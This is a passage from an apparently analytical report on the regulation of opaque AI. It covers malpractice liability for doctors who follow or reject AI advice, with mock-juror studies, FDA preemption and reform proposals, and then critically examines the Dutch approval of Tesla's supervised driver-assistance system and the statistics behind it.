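*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanations. It argues that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model, and the doctor then infers why. If the map highlights a patch of lung, she assumes that the model responded to the abnormality she would look for there. The model may have responded to something else in the same place, as may have happened with the optic disc in Sourget and colleagues' experiment. The paper recommends thorough validation instead of explaining predictions for individual patients, though it accepts that explanation methods can help developers find faults. Jabbour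 and colleagues' results support its account of how doctors use explanations.

Other researchers want certification to include explanation methods. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) compare these methods to a structural inspection, which shows why a bridge stands as well as that it has stood so far. They would check whether a model relies on features that make scientific sense, watch how its explanations shift under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. Regulators could then move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and would have a record to examine after a failure. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and must themselves be validated.

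Giving these explanations to an examiner is more promising than giving them to a busy doctor, because an examiner has weeks, can compare thousands of cases and can test each suspicion by changing the inputs. For instance, SHAP helped Sourget and colleagues spot that a network was using a pacemaker as a clue. But the approach suits engineering better than medicine, because engineers can compare a model's behaviour with known physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, and medicine has few laws that exact. An explanation that looks sound should therefore not excuse a poor test result, though a suspicious one is a good reason to demand more tests.

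Current research on the insides of neural networks could strengthen such inspections. If Cammarata is right that people can understand most individual neurons, an examiner might find a neuron that responds to chest drains and ask why a detector of collapsed lungs has it. That would be better evidence than a heat map because it comes from the network's own parts. This method would not help with Epic's current model, which is made of decision trees and has no neurons. It also would not show that a network works at a new hospital or give a doctor something she could check in the few minutes she has for an alert. For now, the research gives regulators no reason to accept an explanation in place of external validation.

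## Malpractice claims when doctors follow or reject an AI's advice

A doctor who can't check an AI's reasoning still has to accept or reject its advice, and if the patient is harmed, she may have to defend that choice in court. In American malpractice cases, courts judge her by the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how that standard applies when an AI makes a recommendation in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*.

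### One lung nodule, eight outcomes

The paper's example was a cancer drug, but its analysis also applies to a scan. Suppose a CT scan shows a small nodule in a man's lung, and standard care is to scan him again in six months. A biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue through a needle, would find any cancer sooner, but the needle can collapse the lung. The hospital's AI analyzes the scan and recommends either a biopsy now or another scan in six months.

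| AI's advice | The nodule | Doctor's response | What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (standard care) | Harmless, so the AI is right | Follows, waits | No injury | – |
| Wait (standard care) | Harmless, so the AI is right | Rejects, orders biopsy | Collapsed lung | Doctor |
| Wait (standard care) | Cancer, so the AI is wrong | Follows, waits | Cancer spreads | Patient |
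| Wait (standard care) | Cancer, so the AI is wrong | Rejects, orders biopsy | Early treatment | – |
| Biopsy (not standard) | Cancer, so the AI is right | Follows, orders biopsy | Early treatment | – |
| Biopsy (not standard) | Cancer, so the AI is right | Rejects, waits | Cancer spreads | Patient |
| Biopsy (not standard) | Harmless, so the AI is wrong | Follows, orders biopsy | Collapsed lung | Doctor |
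| Biopsy (not standard) | Harmless, so the AI is wrong | Rejects, waits | No injury | – |

The doctor loses a malpractice claim only when she orders a biopsy that injures a man with a harmless nodule, whether or not the AI recommended it. If she waits and the nodule is cancer, the man probably can't recover damages from her, even if the AI correctly recommended a biopsy, because waiting is standard care.

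This gives her a reason to use the AI only to confirm what she would do anyway, as MedTech Dive noted in its summary of the article. Suppose the AI recommends a biopsy for 100 such patients, 60 of whom have cancer. If she waits, the 60 cancers grow for another six months, but she is fairly safe from liability. If she orders the biopsies, she catches all 60 early. But if the needle collapses a lung in one patient in five, 8 of the 40 patients with harmless nodules could sue over the injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect doctors in this position to reject counterintuitive advice even when it is correct.

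Opacity adds to the pressure because the AI gives the doctor only a recommendation. A colleague who wanted a biopsy could point to the nodule's ragged edge, which the doctor could check herself and later cite in court as her reason. For the AI's advice, she can cite at most an error rate, if somebody has measured it on patients like this one.

The standard of care can change as doctors change their practice. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they penalised doctors for rejecting its advice. One reason is that many American courts protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Once enough doctors order biopsies on the AI's advice, that rule would protect them too, but it would also keep protecting doctors who wait, perhaps for years after waiting had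 become the worse choice.

### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

If a malpractice case goes to trial in the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether laypeople judge these choices as the legal analysis predicts. They recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 responses, excluding the others mainly because the participants had misunderstood the story. In each version of the story, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI recommends either the standard drug dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

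Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| High dose, rejected for the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
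| Standard dose, rejected for a non-standard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants thought better of a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on the AI's advice than of one who refused and gave the normal dose. The legal analysis predicts the opposite. By 2023 the difference between those two doctors was small enough to be due to chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest American ratings had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. In both years, participants were hardest on a doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care.

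Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall, and rated accepting the high dose about as reasonable as accepting the standard one. They all worked at academic hospitals, so they may not resemble the experts courts choose.

A jury might therefore forgive the doctor who ordered the man's biopsy on the AI's advice. But real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about the standard of care, and a judge may end a weak case before the jury votes. Neither experiment varied whether the AI could give reasons, so the results can't show how much that matters to jurors.

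### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

Standard care gives less protection to a radiologist who overlooks something on a scan, because overlooking it isn't a usual treatment. She can argue only that a competent colleague might have overlooked it too. If an AI flagged it, the patient's lawyer can use the alert as evidence that it was visible.

Researchers at Brown University tested the effect of such an alert on more than 1,300 people, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. One group of participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another about one who missed a lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

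| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that had also missed the abnormality made no clear difference to the radiologist's defence, but one that had found it seriously weakened the defence. In the brain case, disclosing that half the AI's alerts were false removed this disadvantage. In the cancer case, the same disclosure lowered the figure by less than six points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 136 people.

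The error rate matters because jurors see a distorted sample of the AI's alerts. Radiologists who correctly dismiss a false alert don't get sued, so the only dismissed alert a jury hears about is one that turned out to be right. At Michigan, 87 percent of the patients whom Epic's second sepsis model would have flagged did not develop sepsis. A doctor there who ignored an alert would have a good statistical defence if the hospital had measured the rate and her lawyer presented it. Evidence gathered for certification can therefore help in court without anyone explaining the network.

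In March 2026 the same group published a follow-up with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the scenario, the AI correctly flags a brain scan, the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient. When she had read it before the alert and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. That is close to the 56 percent found without any AI in the earlier experiment. The follow-up can't show how much of the difference came from the second reading and how much from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows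 whether reading twice helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

A second reading takes time that many radiologists don't have. It is quicker for them to protect themselves by agreeing with the AI and ordering another scan, and Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries about this in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The legal analysis thus suggests that doctors choosing a treatment may ignore good advice that departs from standard care, while the scan experiments suggest that radiologists may follow alerts they believe to be false.

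### The hospital

In most US states, a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient can often hold the hospital liable if it presented the doctor as its own. Either way, the patient first has to prove that the doctor was negligent.

That route would not help the woman whose X-ray, which showed a collapsed lung, went unread for two days. No doctor misread it; the network had put it near the back of the queue. She would have to argue that the hospital itself was careless. Courts already expect hospitals to check the competence of their doctors, and a court could extend that duty to software, but American courts have so far decided very little about this. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a product its surgeon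 had chosen. The court left open whether hospitals must investigate the devices they use, and worried that such investigations might only repeat the FDA's work at extra cost.

This worry is less convincing for AI. An implant is the same object everywhere, but Epic's sepsis model needed different alert thresholds at different health systems, so a local test produces information that the FDA doesn't have. *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) argues that although hospitals and doctors can't judge whether an opaque algorithm is accurate, the law should require them to check the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has validated the product. A patient could prove a breach of that duty from purchasing records and emails.

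### The maker, and whether software is a product

Under strict product liability, a patient would not have to prove carelessness, but the rule applies only to products. American courts developed it for physical goods, and most have hesitated to apply it to healthcare software, which they have tended to see as a service that informs a doctor's decision. The patient therefore usually has to sue for negligence.

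*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This reasoning assumes that the doctor can catch the software's mistakes. It suits a program that applies a published guideline, but is hard to defend for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can review. It fails for IDx-DR, which gives its result without a doctor. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 also concerns advice given without a doctor. The plaintiff accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

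Courts may be changing how they assign liability for AI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. However, the one medical ruling in the same article reached the opposite conclusion.

Even if software counts as a product, opacity makes a defect hard to prove. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era*, identify three weaknesses in American law: its tests for a defect, its requirement that a legally responsible party be at fault, and its rules on the burden of proof. They conclude that a patient may have nobody to hold liable if, among other things, the AI worked as designed and its maker complied with safety rules. The European Union has eased the burden of proof for such patients.

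### What FDA certification does in court

Certification can block a patient's lawsuit before anyone examines the defect. Federal law forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the FDA's, and the Supreme Court counts a duty under state injury law as a requirement. Whether the lawsuit is blocked depends on how the device reached the market.

- **Premarket approval blocks most claims.** In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved it after reviewing evidence of its safety and effectiveness, so the Court barred claims that its design, manufacture and labelling broke New York law. Patients can still sue a maker for violating the FDA's own requirements, if state law gives them a matching claim.
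- **510(k) clearance mostly doesn't.** In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker cleared by this route failed. The Court let the claims proceed because the process examines equivalence rather than safety.
- **The effect of De Novo authorisation is unsettled.** A maker can argue that special controls, such as those for retinal software, are federal safety requirements like the ones in *Riegel*. A patient can answer that the review was less demanding than premarket approval. The Supreme Court has not decided.

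Because so few AI devices have gone through premarket approval, the makers of nearly all medical AI can still be sued. This makes some sense, since a maker is protected only after the FDA has examined its evidence closely. But the makers of opaque software may keep that protection after the evidence no longer applies. A network that worked well in its approval trial can fail on a new scanner, and the old approval could still block an injured patient's claim. Hospital software that isn't legally a device gets no such protection.

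### Contracts and insurance

Hospitals and vendors divide malpractice losses between themselves by contract, so the party that loses in court may not be the one that finally pays. Suppose the woman wins $2 million from her hospital, and the hospital blames the network. If the contract requires the vendor to reimburse the hospital, the vendor bears the whole loss. If it caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say $100,000, the hospital bears the other $1.9 million. If it requires the hospital to reimburse the vendor, the hospital would pay even if she had sued the vendor and won. She never signed the contract, so it normally can't take away her claim, although the Alabama case shows that a licence can help a developer by defining the doctor's role. IDx's promise to accept responsibility for diagnostic errors is an exception to the usual terms of such contracts.

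If a doctor's malpractice policy excludes injuries that involve AI, she has to pay the damages and legal costs for those injuries herself, and a patient may win a judgment that she can't afford to pay. An exclusion can also lead the doctor and insurer to dispute what caused the error. If she misread a scan after an AI wrongly reported it as clear, the insurer could argue that the injury involved AI, while she could argue that it was an ordinary misreading. An opaque system would provide little evidence to settle the dispute.

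Insurers have reason to be cautious because they set prices from past claims, and few of those involve AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, an article for the malpractice insurer MedPro, Cascella warns that the technology is changing faster than standards of care, and that it is unclear whom courts can hold responsible when a system's workings are unknown. It is also unclear how many insurers have added AI exclusions to doctors' policies. A doctor or hospital can at least ask for written cover, which Doctronic obtained for its prescription AI in Utah.

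### How many decisions there are

Courts have decided very few AI malpractice cases, though nobody appears to have published a count. Price and colleagues found "essentially no case law" in 2019. In September 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real cases as a reason for using simulated ones, and in November experts told Bettelheim that there were few precedents. No reported American decision appears to have settled whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting an opaque AI's advice; the Alabama ruling concerned the developer's role.

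The small number of rulings doesn't show that injuries are rare, because most malpractice cases settle privately, those that go to trial take years, and a patient may never learn that software was involved. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first cases naming AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that an organisation that defends about 95 percent of Canada's practising doctors received 46 requests from doctors for advice about AI in the two years to February 2025.

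### Proposals for reform

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals or insurers to be liable for harmful errors by AI that they require doctors to use. The case for protecting doctors is strongest when they had no real choice, such as when software ranks patients without their knowledge. Broad protection would give doctors less reason to question a doubtful result. It could also leave patients worse off, since the doctor is often the easiest defendant to sue and courts still hesitate to hold software makers strictly liable. Legislators would need to enact the developers' duties at the same time as the protection for doctors.

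Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries anywhere in their systems. They reason that medical AI performs differently from place to place, so someone has to adapt and monitor it locally. Liability would shift to a developer that kept secret the information needed to do this. That rule would have suited Epic's first sepsis model. For a neural network, lawmakers would have to define the necessary information, since the weights alone would be of little use to a hospital. Validation results broken down by scanner and patient group would be more useful. The proposal still requires negligence, so it doesn't help a patient injured by the AI when everyone took reasonable care.

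A no-fault fund would help that patient. Price and colleagues mentioned this option in 2019, comparing it to the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which pays without proof of carelessness. Deciding which errors qualify would be difficult. If a tool catches 95 percent of collapsed lungs, the fund could pay all the patients in the other 5 percent, including those whom a radiologist working alone would also have missed. If it paid only for misses that a competent radiologist would have avoided, experts would again have to argue about reasonable care. The fund would also need money from makers or hospitals. A flat levy would charge a careless developer no more than a careful one. A levy that rose with each product's error rate would give makers a reason to improve, but it would require measuring those rates in everyday use, which ECRI is only now starting to do.

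## The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised, a neural network from Tesla that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches. The Netherlands was the first EU country to allow the system, and RDW had to use an exemption for technology that existing rules did not provide for. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, but legally the car does not drive itself. Much like a doctor who receives an AI's advice, the driver must judge an output without knowing the reasons for it, and she may have only a second or two to overrule it.

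### The network and the driver

The system uses images from eight cameras to plan the car's path. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence file for the exemption, describes a network that learned by imitating good human driving. The system can change lanes, leave a motorway, respond to traffic lights and drive through roundabouts.

Another camera watches the driver. She may take her hands off the wheel, but according to RDW she must keep her eyes on the road and her hands ready. The car warns her if she looks away and temporarily disables the system if she keeps doing so. If she ignores an order to take over, the car slows to a stop. She remains legally responsible throughout, although a Florida jury has held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its older Autopilot system.

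Because FSD Supervised counts as driver assistance, RDW had to judge the network and the driver together. Tesla also argues for this, writing that looking only at how the system carries out manoeuvres would overlook the driver monitoring, education and warnings. But when the two are judged together, a good safety record may be partly due to the driver.

### Regulation 171 and Article 39

UN Regulation 171 governs systems of this kind. According to Electrek (2026), it requires the maker to take measures against overreliance, report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) counts more than 400 individual requirements.

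Tesla said that it could not meet all of them because its network chooses a path by continuous, probabilistic optimisation, while the regulation assumes a system that follows fixed rules. It asked for five exemptions:

- On motorways, the system may start manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, and need not ask the driver to hold the wheel as long as the camera can see her.
- It may do the same on all other roads.
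- It may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver about her attention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
- It may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows such exemptions. The maker has to explain why its technology doesn't fit the rules and provide test results showing that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is provisional and normally applies only in the country that grants it, as Luxembourg's transport minister explained in *Tesla FSD Supervised et reconnaissance de l'homologation RDW au Luxembourg* (Backes, 2026). Other countries may recognise it while the EU decides whether to extend it to all member states. Ford had already used the procedure for a system that allows hands-off driving on motorways.

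The exemption suits an opaque system because the maker has to demonstrate a level of safety but does not have to explain individual decisions. It also makes the authority's job harder. An inspector can check a cornering limit with instruments on a test track, but checking that a system is "at least as safe" requires comparing accident rates, which is difficult because serious accidents are rare.

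### What RDW examined

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe. At an average of 50 km/h, 3,000 hours of driving would cover only 150,000 km, so most of that distance probably came from Tesla's own test cars. RDW says that it checked how Tesla collected the data and whether they were complete and accurate, and that its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

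RDW then compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD Supervised but met European safety rules. These are a better baseline than the average car, which is older and may have no automatic emergency braking. However, Tesla's staff drove the test cars, while ordinary owners drove the others. RDW has not said whether it adjusted for this difference, nor has it published the results.

Tesla acknowledges a related problem with its customer driving data in its file. It could separate motorways from city streets but could not account for weather, traffic or time of day. Suppose that the system and human drivers are equally safe, with one collision per million km in dry weather and four in rain, and that a quarter of all driving is in rain. If owners use the system only when it is dry, it will have one collision per million km, while cars driven by hand in all weathers will have 1.75.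 The system would appear 43 percent safer only because it was used in better weather.

Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, such as those that set off an airbag, than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. But manually driven Teslas crash less often in Europe than in North America. On European motorways they had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, about the same as the 0.118 for FSD in North America. FSD might also crash less often in Europe, but the North American figures can't show whether it would.

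### Test routes in six cities

Tesla's staff also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, 611 times in all. They counted every junction, crossing and traffic light as a test, which the system failed if the safety driver had to intervene. The system passed 99 percent of more than 230,000 tests, but failed 2.5 percent of those at traffic lights and 7 percent at stop signs.

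Tesla reports no safety-critical events on these routes, but the system failed nearly four tests per drive, or about one every 10 km. Tesla had chosen difficult routes, and the failure count overstates the number of interventions if a single intervention at a junction counted as several failures. Even so, a trained driver was regularly correcting the network.

The number of tests also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Tesla gives the pass rate at junctions as 99.22 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 99.15 to 99.28. An interval that narrow assumes independent tests, but the cars drove through the same junctions repeatedly, and these repetitions provide little evidence about performance at other junctions.

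### What the mileage can show

Tesla reports 1.6 million km of European test driving without a collision caused by the system's performance. RDW puts the distance at 1.8 million km. After approval, owners of nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million km by June, "without any relevant incidents" in RDW's words. By the 3/n rule, driving a given distance without an incident rules out rates above three divided by that distance. The last column below uses Tesla's figure for manually driven cars in Europe, one major collision per 5.65 million km (2,229 in 7.8 billion miles).

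| Distance | Highest rate still plausible after no events | Major collisions expected in hand-driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km (European test data) | 1 per 600,000 km | 0.3 |
| 24 million km (Dutch owners, to June) | 1 per 8 million km | 4 |
| 443 million km (needed to match the US death rate) | 1 per 148 million km | 78 |

The distance driven before approval was too short to compare rates of serious crashes. Over 1.8 million km, hand-driven Teslas would have a nearly three-in-four chance of having no major collision. A system with nine times their rate of major collisions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of having none. The distance was long enough to reveal frequent faults, such as running red lights or braking for no reason, and harsh braking is common enough to compare over such distances. Tesla's file includes such comparisons, but using them to judge the risk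 of deaths assumes that harsh braking and deaths are linked.

The 24 million km are more informative. Hand-driven Teslas covering that distance would have about a 99% chance of at least one major collision. But the result depends on what counts as a relevant incident, which RDW's statement does not define. According to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, Tesla itself reported three collisions over 23.6 million km, all on smaller roads. With three collisions instead of none, the highest plausible rate rises to about one per 3 million km.

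If Tesla counted only major collisions, three would be close to the four expected. If it also counted minor ones, about 17 would be expected, and three would be an impressive result. Reuters' account doesn't give the severity of the collisions, and the totals don't show whether drivers used the system mainly on easy roads.

None of this is strong evidence about deaths. Even one death per 8 million km would be about 18 times the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. At the pace of the first two months, Dutch owners would need almost three years without a death to show that the system matches even the American rate. That result would apply only to supervised driving, so it couldn't justify removing the driver, which requires a separate approval with its own rules.

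### Attention over months of use

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, is most worried about the driver. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that people supervise a system less well as it improves. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and an attentive driver catches 99 in 100. The car crashes once every million km. An update then reduces mistakes to one every 50,000 km, a fifth as many, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 in 100. The car now crashes once every 500,000 km, twice as often as before.

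Tesla's evidence on whether drivers stay attentive is mixed. The company found a third as many signs of fatigue among American drivers using FSD on motorways as among those driving by hand. In North America, the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and Tesla asked for permission to let the system make such lane changes in Europe. More than 90 percent of drivers in European test cars made at least one safety check during a lane change, but they were Tesla's own test drivers and may have been more careful than commuters who have used the system for months.

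Driver monitoring can detect closed eyes or a turned head, but it is less clear that a camera can tell whether a driver who is looking ahead is ready to act. Unlike a family doctor using LumineticsCore, a driver can see when the system is wrong about a red light. That makes her a better safeguard in principle, provided she notices in time that the car isn't going to stop.

### The safety council's questions

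Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. In ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked for evidence that the system adds to the safety provided by compulsory features such as emergency braking. It also asked:

- how well the monitoring copes with a driver holding a phone, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times;
- whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries;
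- how it had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use;
- what it had done about faults under investigation in the United States.

RDW answered some of this in a public explanation in June. It described the tests in general terms but gave no pass rates, reaction times or criteria. It also said that Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. RDW can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if the reports show a problem. RDW had called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April, but in June it called the system "at least as safe". The second claim would be enough for an exemption, but RDW published no data to support either.

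ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash. The United States has the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that examines accidents and publishes its findings, but Europe has no equivalent for cars. ETSC (2026) argues that these crashes should be treated more like aviation accidents, because every car with the same software has the same fault. When a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would analyse incidents in countries that adopt its approval, RDW said it would contact the authorities there and discuss the incidents.

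### Commercial confidentiality

RDW says publishing the details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* draws on emails between RDW and Tesla, obtained through a public-records request. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would never release a certain document, and said the company could not provide more information until this was settled. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld anything at Tesla's request. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany and Denmark, also refused to release data.

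Some secrecy may be justified, because a maker that expects competitors to read its design documents may hand over fewer of them, leaving the authority with less information. But the authority can refuse approval if a maker withholds evidence. It can also publish results without revealing designs, as the FDA did when it published error rates and confidence intervals for IDx-DR but not its code. Tesla has itself published pass rates for junctions, traffic lights and roundabouts, so it is hard to see what RDW would give away by publishing its own.

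Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters that he saw no reason to keep the test details secret. The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause the approval but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament, according to Dutch News' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

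Secrecy matters more because outsiders distrust the figures Tesla does publish. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reports that Reuters asked eleven independent researchers about Tesla's American safety statistics, and ten considered them misleading marketing. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla had presented such statistics to Dutch and Swedish regulators. Karremans said they were not the basis for the approval. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch data, says they differ from the figures on Tesla's website and show a smaller safety advantage. That supports RDW's claim to have done its own work, but nobody outside the authorities can check how good that work was.

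### Investigations in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify their own products, so investigators there examine FSD after drivers have begun using it. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into FSD collisions in poor visibility. By April, when ETSC sent its letter, NHTSA had escalated its inquiry into whether the system detects camera degradation from glare or other problems and warns the driver. A separate investigation covers traffic violations such as running red lights.

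In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also objected to a feature that suggests FSD to drivers who seem drowsy, who may be the least able to supervise it. On 24 June the NTSB began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla, reportedly in self-driving mode, hit a house and killed a woman. Three months earlier, the NTSB had found that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two other fatal crashes.

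RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable because their software and functions differ. If so, a fault in one may be absent from the other, and an open investigation doesn't prove a defect. But RDW's objection also applies to the nearly 2 billion North American miles that Tesla offered as evidence for Europe. Tesla trained both versions by the same method, so the investigations are at least a good guide to what European authorities should test. RDW can't find such faults by reading the network, so it has to recreate the conditions in which they might occur, such as low sun on a camera, and see what the car does.

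### Recognition and revision

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, in May, and Estonia followed. Flanders authorised a test programme of about 5,000 km before recognising the approval in June. Driving that distance without a problem would rule out only problems that occur more than once every 1,700 km. Denmark recognised the approval on the same day as Flanders, although the Danish motoring association reported a serious error during its own assessment. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, twelve countries had recognised the approval by December, most recently Italy.

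Larger countries objected, especially to speeding. The driver could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, or 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. Tesla had cited 680 samples of European driving above the detected limit to defend a separate function that adjusts speed to traffic. In 98 percent of them, its car was no faster than the median of surrounding vehicles. This shows that the car kept pace with other traffic, but not that its speed was safe for cyclists.

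On 3 November RDW approved a maximum speed margin of 10 percent, down from 50 percent, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, which is less likely to suggest that the car needs no supervision. Above 130 km/h the driver must hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Germany had said it would support EU approval if Tesla changed the name and accepted the 10 percent limit, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

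RDW concluded that the November changes would not harm the car's driving and left the approval document as it was. A lower speed cap is easier to assess than a retrained network because it only restricts what the car may do. In Tesla's North American data, the rate of minor collisions on busy city streets fell by 40 percent between 2024 and 2025, which the company attributes partly to better software. After a change that large, the 1.8 million km would be data about a version that nobody uses any more. RDW does not appear to have said publicly how much new evidence a retrained network would need. Its monthly reports may reveal a large change, but only after owners have driven with the update.

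By late November, RDW had not had to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is weaker than the June statement, because an authority can learn of an incident and decide that it doesn't need to act.

### The vote in Brussels

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which all 27 EU countries have a vote, will make the next decision. The European Commission postponed the expected discussion to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. Approval needs votes from at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A country that recognises the Dutch approval at home does not have to vote yes. In June, Estonia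 already allowed the system but was still undecided about the EU vote, according to Just Auto.

The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. In a letter reported by Jakobi, the Commission said that everyone involved still thought the system needed technical changes to resolve safety concerns before it could go on sale across the EU. France first opposed the system, then decided to run its own tests, and announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' reports, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee approves the system, Tesla can offer it in every EU country. If the committee votes no, the approvals in the Netherlands and the countries that followed it will lapse after six months.

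## Driverless cars and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are switched on. The rules cover cars with no driver and cars whose driver may look away until the system prompts them to take over. They don't cover Tesla's system in the Netherlands, because a human has to supervise it constantly. When no human is supervising, the maker has to show that the car is safe on its own.

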